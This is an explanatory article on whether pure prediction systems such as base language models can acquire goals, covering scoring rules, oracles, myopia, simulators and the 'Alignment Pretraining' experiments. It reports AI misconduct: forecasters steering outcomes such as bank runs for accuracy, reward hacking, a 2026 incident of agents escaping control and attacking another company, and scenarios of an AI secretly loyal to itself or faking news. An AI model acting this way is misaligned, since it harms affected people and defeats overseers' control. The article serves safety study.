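# Pure prediction systems: whether they can come to pursue goals, and how their forecasts change what they forecast

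## What a pure predictor is and why people hoped it would be safe

A pure predictor is a system trained only to assign probabilities to data, such as the chance of rain tomorrow or the chance of each possible next word in a sentence. Training adjusts it only according to how much probability it gave to the actual outcome, and does not reward it for the effects of its outputs. The most familiar pure predictors are large language models in the first stage of training, before companies turn them into chat assistants. Researchers who worry that advanced AI systems might pursue goals of their own have long been interested in pure predictors, because a system that only states probabilities seems to have nothing to pursue. Whether this is true is disputed, and the answer depends on details of how prediction works.

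### Learning a distribution from text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To train one, developers gather a large body of text, the corpus. At each position in the corpus, the model receives the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then looks up the actual next token and computes a penalty called the log loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

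Predicting one token at a time is enough to define a distribution over whole texts, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the total log loss on a text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole text.

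A simple example shows which forecasts the penalty favours. Suppose the words "Tomorrow will be" occur ten times in a corpus, followed six times by "sunny", three times by "rainy" and once by "snowy". Here are three forecasts for the next word and their average log loss over the ten cases.

| Forecast | sunny | rainy | snowy | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the frequencies | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.898 |
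| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.099 |
| Overconfident | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1.212 |

No other set of three probabilities has a lower loss than the first row, whose loss of 0.898 measures how unpredictable the data are. The overconfident forecast correctly makes sun the most likely outcome but still does worse than the uniform one, because its loss is so high on the four days without sun. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that minimising log loss amounts to maximum likelihood, the classical method of choosing the model under which the observed data were most probable.

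The model outputs a list of probabilities. To produce text, a separate program samples a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again. In the toy case, it would sample "sunny" about six times in ten. The training described above doesn't use sampling. During training, the next token always comes from the corpus, so the model's predictions never change the data it has to predict next.

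Conditioning means giving a predictor some observations and asking what would go with them. If four of the ten weather sentences come from articles that mention January, and one of those four continues with "sunny", two with "rainy" and one with "snowy", then the probability of "rainy" given "January" is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5, compared with 0.3 without it. A prompt conditions a language model in the same way, on a larger scale. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) builds a safety strategy on this view of prompts. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the entire process that produces the training data, in which events happen, people write about them on the internet, and developers collect, filter and tokenise the text.

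In this comparison, a user can condition only on what the camera shows. A prompt that begins with a newspaper's name conditions on a text that bears the name, and many texts bear a newspaper's name even though the newspaper never printed them. Conditioning on a future event also changes what is likely to be true at earlier times. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, learning that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow makes it very likely that the treasure is already there today. The prompt changes which worlds the prediction is about without causing anything in them, and the user may not have foreseen which worlds those would be.

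### Why honesty gives the best score when the forecast has no influence

Log loss is one of a family of penalties called proper scoring rules. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if, on average, no forecast scores better than the probability the forecaster actually believes, and strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse. In 1950, Glenn Brier published the second-best-known example, after log loss. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him as the first to look for a rule that forecasters could not exploit by misreporting their beliefs.

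Brier's penalty is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability of, say, rain, and y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is q. Their expected penalty for announcing p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right does not depend on p. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the predictor minimizes its expected penalty by reporting honestly. If q is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for announcing 0.7, 0.25 for announcing 0.9, and 0.30 for announcing 1.

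Some sensible-looking scoring rules reward exaggeration instead of honesty. If the penalty were the distance |p − y|, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for an honest forecast and 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so would do best to exaggerate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that the skill scores meteorologists use, which compare a forecaster's average score with that of a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

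The calculation holds q fixed while the announced probability p varies. This is a safe assumption for rain, because forecasts do not affect the weather. It needs justification for a bank run or an election, where a forecast may change how people act. If p changes q, the argument for honesty does not hold as it stands.

Gneiting and Raftery describe two uses for proper scoring rules. They can motivate a forecaster who wants a good score to report honestly, and they can serve as the loss that a statistician minimises to fit a model. Only the first use requires someone with a motive. In the second, a program adjusts parameters to reduce the loss, and strict propriety guarantees that, given enough data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest at the true distribution. People easily carry the idea of a motive over to the second use and say that a language model "wants" low loss. The mathematics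 doesn't justify that description, but it doesn't rule out such a want arising in training either.

### Oracles, tools and agents

The hope that question-answering machines would be safer than ones that act is older than large language models. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied what they call Oracle AI, an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They thought even this narrow design presented considerable challenges, and they devote much of the paper to methods of controlling it.

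In May of the same year Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed a powerful AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps. The software considers many routes, scores each by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. It has no reason to trick the driver into taking that route.

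Karnofsky explained the difference between agents and tools in a passage that a reader later reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Both kinds of program calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out the action, whereas a tool only reports the calculation to a user. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate it from the calculation, and he thought that nearly all existing software already worked this way. He also held that a tool, which would have no goals, differs from the Singularity Institute's idea of an oracle. He read the literature on oracles as describing an agent locked in a box, which would need guarding because it would have goals.

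Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had already given one answer in an earlier essay that Karnofsky quotes. He argued that a machine must search an enormous space efficiently to find superhuman answers, and that it needs goals to do so, if only to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, which seems fair, since a route planner also searches efficiently. Yudkowsky's fuller reply, acknowledged in a September 2012 note on Karnofsky's post, addressed the reporting step instead. To turn the innocent-sounding instruction "show the user the plan" into code, a programmer has to write down a criterion for choosing one report over another. If that criterion refers to the user's beliefs or reactions, the system can end up choosing reports for their effect on the user. For example, suppose a route planner scores its reports by whether the driver ends up with a correct idea of the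 arrival time. It would tend to recommend a slow, empty road over a fast one with unpredictable traffic, even though nobody asked it to prefer slow roads, and it would do this without deceiving the driver.

That is a good objection to some tools, but it is less clear how far it applies to a pure predictor, which does less than Karnofsky's tool. A pure predictor does not rank actions or choose among reports by their effect on a reader. It corresponds to the one component of his scheme that predicts what would follow from each action. A commenter under the repost noticed how much Karnofsky had left to that component. It could predict what happens if people carry out the action, or what happens if the program outputs it. These predictions can differ, and the 2012 discussion did not settle which one the component should make.

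Other commenters correctly objected that people would build agents anyway, since agents are faster and more useful. But this objection concerns whether society will make do with tools, and doesn't affect the claim that a tool would be safe.

Language models made the old hope concrete. Hubinger and colleagues judged that carefully conditioning predictive models was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of such systems. First, they thought a user could steer a predictor effectively towards many different ends, although they saw difficulties in doing so. Second, prediction is a simple objective, which made them more hopeful that training would produce a system that only predicts. They assumed throughout that such a predictor is myopic, meaning that it chooses each prediction only for that prediction's accuracy. It does not, for instance, make an easy-to-continue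 remark now so that the following words will be easier to predict.

Hubinger and colleagues' favourable verdict applies only to a model that already is a myopic predictor, and they acknowledge that one cannot tell from the training task alone what sort of mechanism training has produced. The candidates they list include a loose collection of heuristics, a predictive model of the world, an agent that minimises its loss, and a deceptive agent seeking power. All of these might look much the same on the training data. If all one knows about a model is that it learned from a prediction task, they write, it could behave in any way on inputs unlike its training data. Even for a myopic predictor, they describe some of the remaining dangers as potentially fatal, above all the danger that the model predicts the output of other, malign AI systems.

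### What the label covers in 2026

A base model is a language model that has been trained on a text corpus but has had no further training as an assistant or agent. Base models are pure predictors in the sense used here. So are forecasting systems, such as those that give probabilities for weather, floods or wind farm output, if their developers fit them only for accuracy.

The assistants and agents that companies deploy differ from base models because developers train them further after the corpus. Developers usually begin with examples of good answers, often using the same log loss, so the model is still only predicting text, though from a much more selective set. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a human rater or an automatic check gives it a reward, and the training program raises the probability of answers that earned a high one. At this stage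 no corpus supplies the correct next token, and outputs become more likely based on how the grader scores them or, for an agent that runs programs, what they accomplish.

This change measurably affects calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains why log loss should push a model towards calibration. Training has not reached even a local minimum if the loss could still be lowered by multiplying the probabilities of all answers above some probability threshold by the same factor, then rescaling so that the total is again one. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, a 2023 model, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and visibly less so after it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*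 (2026) reports more generally that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and that later training harms calibration even where it improves accuracy. The theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts calibration only for models trained with log loss. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, but does not rule it out.

Calibration is not a test for goals, because a model can lose its calibration without acquiring a goal, and a calibrated model might have one. The findings do show that a result about base models may not apply to the assistants made from them, or vice versa. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether models trained by reinforcement learning from human ratings are still best understood as predictors, since a small amount of this training may do little more than condition the base model on good answers.

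In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped the company's control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. According to OpenAI, the model that drove the attack was an internal research model from reinforcement learning runs that began in May and June. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports, citing OpenAI's technical report, that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. The incident is strong evidence about what can result from training that selects actions by their results. It is not direct evidence for or against the safety of pure predictors, because nobody ran the comparison that would separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of prediction training.

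Two questions about pure predictors are still open. The first is whether goals can arise in a system that learns only to predict, or pass through it from the people and machines whose behaviour it predicts. The second is what happens when somebody reads its forecasts and acts on them, so that q in Brier's calculation starts to depend on p.

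## How predicting, having a goal and having an influence differ

A predictor can represent someone else's goals, search for an answer, or move a market without having a goal of its own. People who discuss the dangers of prediction often take evidence of one of these four things as evidence of another. Here, a system counts as goal-directed only if it selects its outputs because of the outcomes it expects them to cause.

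### Five things that look alike

A model trained to predict a chess champion's moves from records of past games has to capture in some way that the champion tries to win, because this explains most of the moves. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting an agent in this way from being an agent. On the paper's account, an honest predictor can model other people's plans and lies, and can even predict the effects of its own published answers, so long as it does not choose the answers to bring about those effects.

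The chess model might also search internally. To predict the champion's move, it could run through candidate moves and replies and look for the champion's best line. This search uses winning as a criterion, but only to compute a probability. If the champion habitually misplays a certain endgame, an accurate model will put most of its probability on the losing move. Commenters on the post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* disagree about whether the best predictor would also choose its outputs for the results they bring about. Finding a search inside a model would not settle this, because the question is about what training produces.

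A forecaster can have a large influence on an outcome without aiming at it. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast. Any published forecast of 25% or more frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, which raises the chance of failure to 95%. A lower forecast reassures them, and the chance falls to 20%. An analyst who studies the accounts and honestly announces 30% will probably bring the bank down without meaning to.

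Now suppose the analyst is a model, and its developers publish each forecast, wait for the outcome, and adjust the model to reduce its Brier penalty. The expected penalty is 0.47 for announcing 30%, 0.16 for announcing 20%, and about 0.05 for announcing 95%. The scoring arrangement therefore rewards influence, since the 95% forecast ruins the bank and gets the best score. That reward is a feature of the arrangement, and a model that has met few such banks may still announce 30% because training has not yet taught it to do anything else. Bengio and colleagues warn that selecting a predictor by its errors after deployment would create pressure to steer the world. Such pressure can exist for some time before any model responds to it, and whether models would respond is an empirical question.

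### Agency as a matter of degree

LawZero, the AI safety organisation behind the work of Bengio and colleagues, wants to build a very intelligent predictor with no goals, called the Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains what this predictor would lack by dividing agency into three parts, each of which a system can have more or less of.

Affordances are the actions available to the system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the environment to others, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that fits the preference. Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three, and Fornasiere and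 colleagues argue that removing any one of them greatly reduces the danger. For example, a highly intelligent system with strong preferences cannot affect anything if it has no affordances, and a system with many affordances has no reason to use them toward any particular outcome if it has no preferences.

They count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. In their view, a language model that only captures the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but developers can easily make it goal-directed through further training or the software they build around it. Even without further training, the model often produces text like an agent's, because the humans it imitates are agents.

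The account is useful because it separates intelligence from preference, which many arguments about AI conflate. It has two weaknesses when the system is a forecaster. One is that a published probability is only a display, like the reading on a scale, but it is enough to start a run at the invented bank. How much a forecaster can do depends on how many people trust it, so its affordances can grow without any change to the system.

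The other weak spot is what counts as a preference. Fornasiere and colleagues write that a classifier trained in the ordinary way has no goal, but that one whose training gives double weight to one class has a preference. If developers doubled the weight on bank failures, a model would learn to report about 46% when the true chance of failure was 30%. This biased model has a preference in their sense, but it is not goal-directed in the stricter sense of selecting its output for the outcome, because it would report 46% whatever the effect on the bank.

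### Tests for a goal

Nobody can observe a system's preferences directly, so several researchers have proposed tests. Bengio and colleagues suggest a behavioural test. They say that intention is hard to establish but leaves statistical evidence, because a system that aims at something will reliably reach an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. For example, if a visitor opens a ten-digit combination lock on the first attempt on ten different days, an observer can conclude that the visitor isn't guessing.

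An older approach, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, treats a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict what it does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a numerical measure. For a candidate goal, they model how a system pursuing it would behave at each level of competence, assuming that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible. The measure is how much better the best-fitting of these models predicts the system's actual behaviour than guessing that every action is equally likely.

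MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that steps towards some cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. A coin-flip model of the mouse has an average log loss of 0.69, and the best model of an imperfect cheese-seeker has 0.50. The mouse's score for goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese and one that always avoids it both score 0.69, because the score reflects how far the behaviour is organised around the cheese. They prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. On this measure a weather forecaster cannot be directed towards rain, but a bank analyst could be directed towards bank failures, because an analyst can affect them.

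Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that no such measure of goal-directedness is objective. If a mouse searches a maze that contains no cheese, every path is equally good, so its score cannot show whether it was looking for cheese. It is also unclear which goal to test. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and these goals often lead to the same steps. They conclude that a score only measures how well a formal model fits the system. This seems right, but researchers can still compare rival descriptions of a goal when these lead to different predictions in a new situation.

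*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes deliberately changing how a system's actions affect the world to see whether its behaviour changes. The paper defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would adapt if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper presents this as a way to tell directed influence from incidental influence. The test suits forecasters well because it examines what would happen if the forecast had a different effect, not just how large the effect was.

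### Myopic and consequence-blind predictors

People easily confuse two properties that might keep a predictor from steering events. One is the myopia that Hubinger and colleagues assumed, under which only the accuracy of the current prediction counts. The other is consequence-blindness, which means that the predictor ignores how its forecast will affect the event when choosing that forecast.

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe two ways for a predictor to go wrong that myopia would rule out. If it maximised its total accuracy over all the questions it would ever answer, it would do best by bringing about a rapid stream of easy questions. If it minimised its total error, it would do best by discouraging people from asking anything. In both cases it might give a worse answer today to get easier or fewer questions later, which a myopic predictor would not do.

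But a myopic predictor can still steer the event it is asked about. At the invented bank, two forecasts are accurate once published, 20% and 95%. A predictor that maximises only its score on this one question will announce 95%, because the outcome is then nearly certain. Hubinger and colleagues point out that myopically maximising accuracy creates an incentive to find a forecast that makes the outcome both likely and stable. Not every myopic predictor would do this. Rubi and Johannes note that one might simply report its own probability estimates without maximising any score, and it would then have no incentive to choose one accurate forecast over another.

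Consequence-blindness does not guarantee myopia either, if the predictor ignores only its forecast's effect on the event being forecast. Imagine an analyst who assumes that published forecasts don't affect whether banks fail, and so estimates a bank's chance of failure at 30%. The analyst also knows that alarming reports lead the client to ask about obscure foreign banks, which are hard to assess, and announces 20% to avoid those questions. This analyst is blind to the forecast's effect on the bank but is not myopic. Rubi and Johannes, who introduced the term consequence-blindness, use it more broadly, for a predictor that ignores any connection between its prediction and the world. A predictor that is blind in this broad sense is also myopic. The broad sense is much harder to pin down, however, since Hubinger and colleagues list effects through human readers, other AI systems that anticipate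 the forecast, and the questions people ask next.

A predictor can be both myopic and consequence-blind and still influence what it forecasts. The honest analyst who announces a 30% chance that the bank will fail may have both properties, yet depositors still rush to withdraw their money. Consequence-blindness also makes the forecast less accurate here, since the bank fails 95% of the time after a forecast of 30%. Both properties describe how a predictor chooses its forecasts, unlike consequence-invariance, which describes how developers train it.

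### Four cases

A thermostat, the chess model and two bank analysts show where the definitions differ. The honest analyst announces 30%. The steering analyst announces 95% because the bank run will make that forecast true. Each entry in the table shows whether the system has a goal under that definition. Kenton and colleagues discuss the thermostat, while the other entries are new applications of the definitions.

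| Case | Three-part account | Behavioural test | Intentional stance | Would it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Slightly | Yes | Yes | Only together with its designers |
| Chess model | No, as a predictor | Yes, if software plays its moves | Yes, but a rival description fits better | No |
| Honest analyst | No | Depends on the comparison | No | No |
| Steering analyst | Depends on whether being right is an outcome | Only over many forecasts | Yes | Yes |

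A thermostat that keeps a room near 20 degrees all winter does something random switching would almost never achieve, and assuming that it wants the room at 20 degrees predicts its behavior very well. But if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still turn it on when the room was cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore deny that the thermostat alone is an agent. They do count the thermostat together with its design process as one, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way, since the system's policy stops adapting once training ends, but retraining in a changed environment would produce a different policy.

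In the chess model, too, the aim comes from somewhere else, in this case from the champion whose recorded games it was trained to predict. If software plays the model's most probable move in each position, the model will beat ordinary players far more often than chance would explain. It therefore passes the behavioural test, which correctly detects the champion's aim of winning. Suppose the software then starts playing the model's moves for the opposing side. An engine that had winning as its goal, and had information about the change, would start recommending blunders. The chess model would carry on as before, because the champion's recorded games have not changed, and retraining it on them would make no difference. This distinguishes the pure predictor from the thermostat and from systems trained by reinforcement learning, because even its training does not respond to the effects of its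 outputs.

The two analysts have the same effect on the bank, and the behavioural test can mislead about both. Suppose there are twenty banks just like the first. The honest analyst announces 30% each time and starts twenty runs. Someone who announced random percentages would start a run three times in four, and would start all twenty only about 0.3% of the time. The honest analyst therefore looks like a saboteur when compared with random announcements. The sensible comparison is with what an honest forecaster would announce, and Bengio and colleagues count departures from honest probabilities in their safety argument.

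At a sound bank, where a calm forecast would leave the chance of failure at 2%, the steering analyst would announce 2%, because survival would then be even more predictable than failure was at the first bank. The analyst's goal in both cases is to be right, not to make banks fail. On the three-part account, whether being right counts as a goal depends on whether "my forecast came true" is an outcome in the environment. It should count, because an analyst with this goal will ruin a bank whenever failure is easier to predict than survival.

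Kenton and colleagues' test distinguishes the two analysts. If deposit insurance made everyone ignore the forecasts, the honest analyst would still announce 30%, while the steering analyst would switch from 95% to 30%. But a third analyst, who wants every published number to be accurate and tosses a coin when either of two numbers would be accurate, would also switch to 30%. This analyst has to take the run into account to be accurate, but has no preference about what happens to the bank. We can tell the coin-tosser from the steering analyst only from repeated choices. Over twenty such banks, the chance that a coin would pick the more predictable outcome every time is about one in a million.

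## Goals that come from the people and AI systems being predicted

The chess model's moves serve the champion's aim of winning, although the model has no such aim itself. A text model's training corpus contains the words of millions of people who were trying to sell, comfort or deceive, and if the model predicts those words well, its output will often serve the same aims.

### From predicted characters to real effects

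Suppose a base model receives an email thread in which a fraudster has used three messages to win a pensioner's trust. The most likely fourth message is a request for bank details, since fraudsters tend to write that at this point. If a program samples this message and sends it, the pensioner may lose money just as if a fraudster had written it. Fraudsters chose similar messages for their effects, and the training data reflects those choices, but the model did not choose this message for its effect.

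This argument holds only if accurate prediction reproduces people's pursuit of goals, not just their vocabulary. In a small example from *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave a base model the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference. In the model's completion, David secretly wants the job himself and writes her a lukewarm reference. A model that tracked neither what David wants nor what Linda doesn't know would have trouble writing this.

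The argument also holds only if a person or program acts on the output. If the fourth email stays in a log file, nobody loses money. The danger therefore depends heavily on how people deploy the model.

*Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer Janus (2022), is the best-known account of this arrangement. Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern how a hungry fox moves and how a rock falls but do not have the fox's goals. Janus calls the trained model a simulator and the characters and things in its text simulacra. On this view, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. A better predictor need not produce more skilled agents, as with the chess champion's misplayed endgame.

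Janus points out that the network's output does not seem to favour any of its characters. The network will continue a story from the villain's side or the hero's, and it may write that a character's plan fails because such plans usually fail in stories. The training data do not favour any one goal either. The people in a corpus want incompatible things, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are not attempts to achieve a goal.

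On a rival reading, which Janus attributes to the writer Gwern, the model is an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus replies that such an agent should try to make its text easier to predict and should resist being switched off. Training rewards neither behaviour, because the training program never samples the model's outputs or scores their consequences. This leaves open whether training could still produce an inner optimiser, a learned search process with an objective of its own.

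The reply also covers only one training run at a time. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* describes what may happen over several. Suppose a model produces an unusually good explanation of a formula, and many users learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs. Those papers and blogs become part of the next model's training data. Training then reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation, partly because the explanation had spread. So even training on text alone can favour computations that make the world's text more like their own output.

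Marks and his co-authors work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they apply the older idea to today's assistants. They propose that a model first learns to simulate many personas, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They do not claim that this idea is original. But their version changes what one should expect of the goals, because developers work to make the Assistant behave consistently across millions of conversations, whereas a character in a story disappears when the scene ends. If the Assistant has a bad goal, that goal will be present in all of those conversations.

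### When the likeliest author is a dangerous AI

The fraudster in the email thread is only as capable as a human, but Hubinger and colleagues worry about what happens when users ask for more than humans can do. A predictor has to estimate who would have written a given text, and the better the work, the more likely an AI author becomes. Exceptional humans would have played an exceptionally strong game of chess in 1990, but by 2022 the players were almost certainly machines. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, once finished an article about the future of AI with a statement that an AI writer had written it.

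The danger arises if the likeliest author is an AI that wants to manipulate its readers. Suppose a user gives a predictor the opening of a complete solution to a very hard research problem. Take these invented numbers:

- The predictor gives a probability of 0.01 that a malign, highly capable AI exists.
- If it exists, the probability that it writes such a text is 0.05.
- The probability that humans write the text without such an AI is 0.0001.

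If these are the only two possible sources, Bayes' rule gives

P(malign AI wrote it | the text exists) = (0.01 × 0.05) / (0.01 × 0.05 + 0.0001) = 0.0005 / 0.0006 ≈ 0.83.

A malign AI was very unlikely to have written the text, but humans were five times less likely to have written it. An accurate predictor would therefore continue the text mostly as the malign AI would. This can happen even if no such AI exists or appears in the corpus, as long as the predictor gives some probability to its existence. The predictor doesn't have to be superhuman either. As Hubinger and colleagues point out, it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

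The next table varies the invented numbers. It keeps the 0.05 fixed and shows the probability that the malign AI is the author.

| Chance that humans write the text | Malign AI exists: 0.01 | Malign AI exists: 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 9% |

The calculation leaves out the possibility that a human writes the text and wrongly claims to have solved the problem. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that there was no single solution. If the chance of a human writing a failed solution under that title is 0.05, the malign AI's share drops from 83% to about 1%, and the user will most likely get a useless text.

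This makes the argument weaker for simple prompts. But users want useful texts, and their attempts to get them bring the danger back. For example, Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding signed testimonials from experts to the prompt, so that the model doesn't continue it as a joke or fiction. Testimonials make failed human solutions less likely, but they do much less to rule out text from a malign AI that can write a convincing solution or forge the signatures.

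### Asking for human authors, and asking for less

Hubinger and colleagues' main reply is to condition on human authors. A prompt can describe a world in which powerful AI is unlikely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. They also consider a nuclear war in which some safety researchers survive and keep working for years without AI. Such a scenario only has to be plausible to the model, not desirable.

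But a prompt contains only reports of events, which a capable AI could fake. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 0.001 to the chip disaster and 0.01 to the possibility that a malign AI already exists and would certainly fake news of one. Given such a report, the malign AI is about ten times as likely as the disaster. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that conditioning on anything a malign AI could fake is unsafe if it is less probable than such an AI already existing.

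Developers could instead train only on text from before capable AI existed, or remove AI-written text from the corpus, in the hope that the model learns to predict a data-collection process that never records AI output. But the filter would have to be close to perfect, and nobody knows how to control what a model learns about how its data is collected. A malign AI could also persuade humans to write what it wanted, and their text would pass the filter.

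A more modest remedy is to ask for no more than the model can do. Hubinger and colleagues suggest preparing a list of increasingly ambitious requests, measuring how good the answers are, and stopping when they no longer improve. Beyond this point, a more ambitious request makes an AI author more likely without improving the answer. In the middle column of the table, the malign AI's share falls from 83% to 5% if users ask for something that humans write with probability 0.01 instead of 0.0001.

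A 5% chance that an answer has a malign author is still high for someone who wants many answers. If the chances were independent, a user could expect one such answer in every twenty, so splitting a large project into small requests carries its own risk. But the chances need not be independent. For example, a predictor that was certain no malign AI existed would give safe answers every time.

These remedies work least well in the right-hand column, where a malign AI is likely to exist. There, the predicted author is as likely to be a malign AI as a human, even for a request that humans meet with probability 0.01. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that, without a remedy, conditioning is safe mainly in worlds that were going to be safe anyway. Remedies are most useful in dangerous worlds, where conditioning on human authors is hardest. Asking for less still helps in those worlds, but it means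 giving up the superhuman work that made the method attractive.

All this assumes a predictor that weighs small probabilities about authors sensibly. Nobody has shown that language models do this for authors they have never encountered, and the GPT-3.5 examples show only that a model can produce a guess about authorship. (Whether a predictor might suspect that someone is simulating its data is a related problem with its own literature.)

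### What text about AI does to a model

A simpler worry, which is easier to test, is that a model trained on many stories and papers about AIs that deceive people may learn to predict that an AI assistant will do the same. When developers then tell the model that it is an AI assistant, it may deceive people itself. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. They tested it by training models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI.

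Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary web text. A second trained on text filtered with a list of blocked terms, which removed most discussion of AI and flagged about 9% of the main corpus. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction. One model's synthetic documents showed AIs behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

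The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The researchers wrote thousands of synthetic documents for each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles. They wrote none for the 1,503 based on textbooks, to test whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices.

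| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The bottom row is the most impressive. The good examples had almost the same effect on scenarios the synthetic documents did not cover, so the model had learned more than a list of answers.

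The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. With two options, random guessing gives 50%, so a model at 51% has no clear preference for the misaligned action. The added documents also made no difference to the textbook scenarios. Removing AI discussion did lower the rate on both sets, which suggests that ordinary web text does some harm. But the filter removed nearly all text about AI, both neutral and hostile, so the result doesn't show that the hostile text caused the harm.

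Next, Tice and colleagues trained all four models further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model with bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has seen plenty of it.

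Tice and colleagues found that documents describing malign AI made the finished assistant lastingly more malign when they were added only near the end of training, but not when they were spread throughout it. The experiment therefore only partly supports the claim Marks and his co-authors cite it for, that such descriptions make the finished assistant more malign.

Adding good examples late in base training also worked. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of base training chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time after the further training, close to the 13.2% for a model whose base training included them throughout. The models trained on good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average in tests of general ability.

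Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs with different random seeds, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Their models only chose between two written options and never carried out a plan. The further training also did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach models to reason, which might strengthen or remove the effect.

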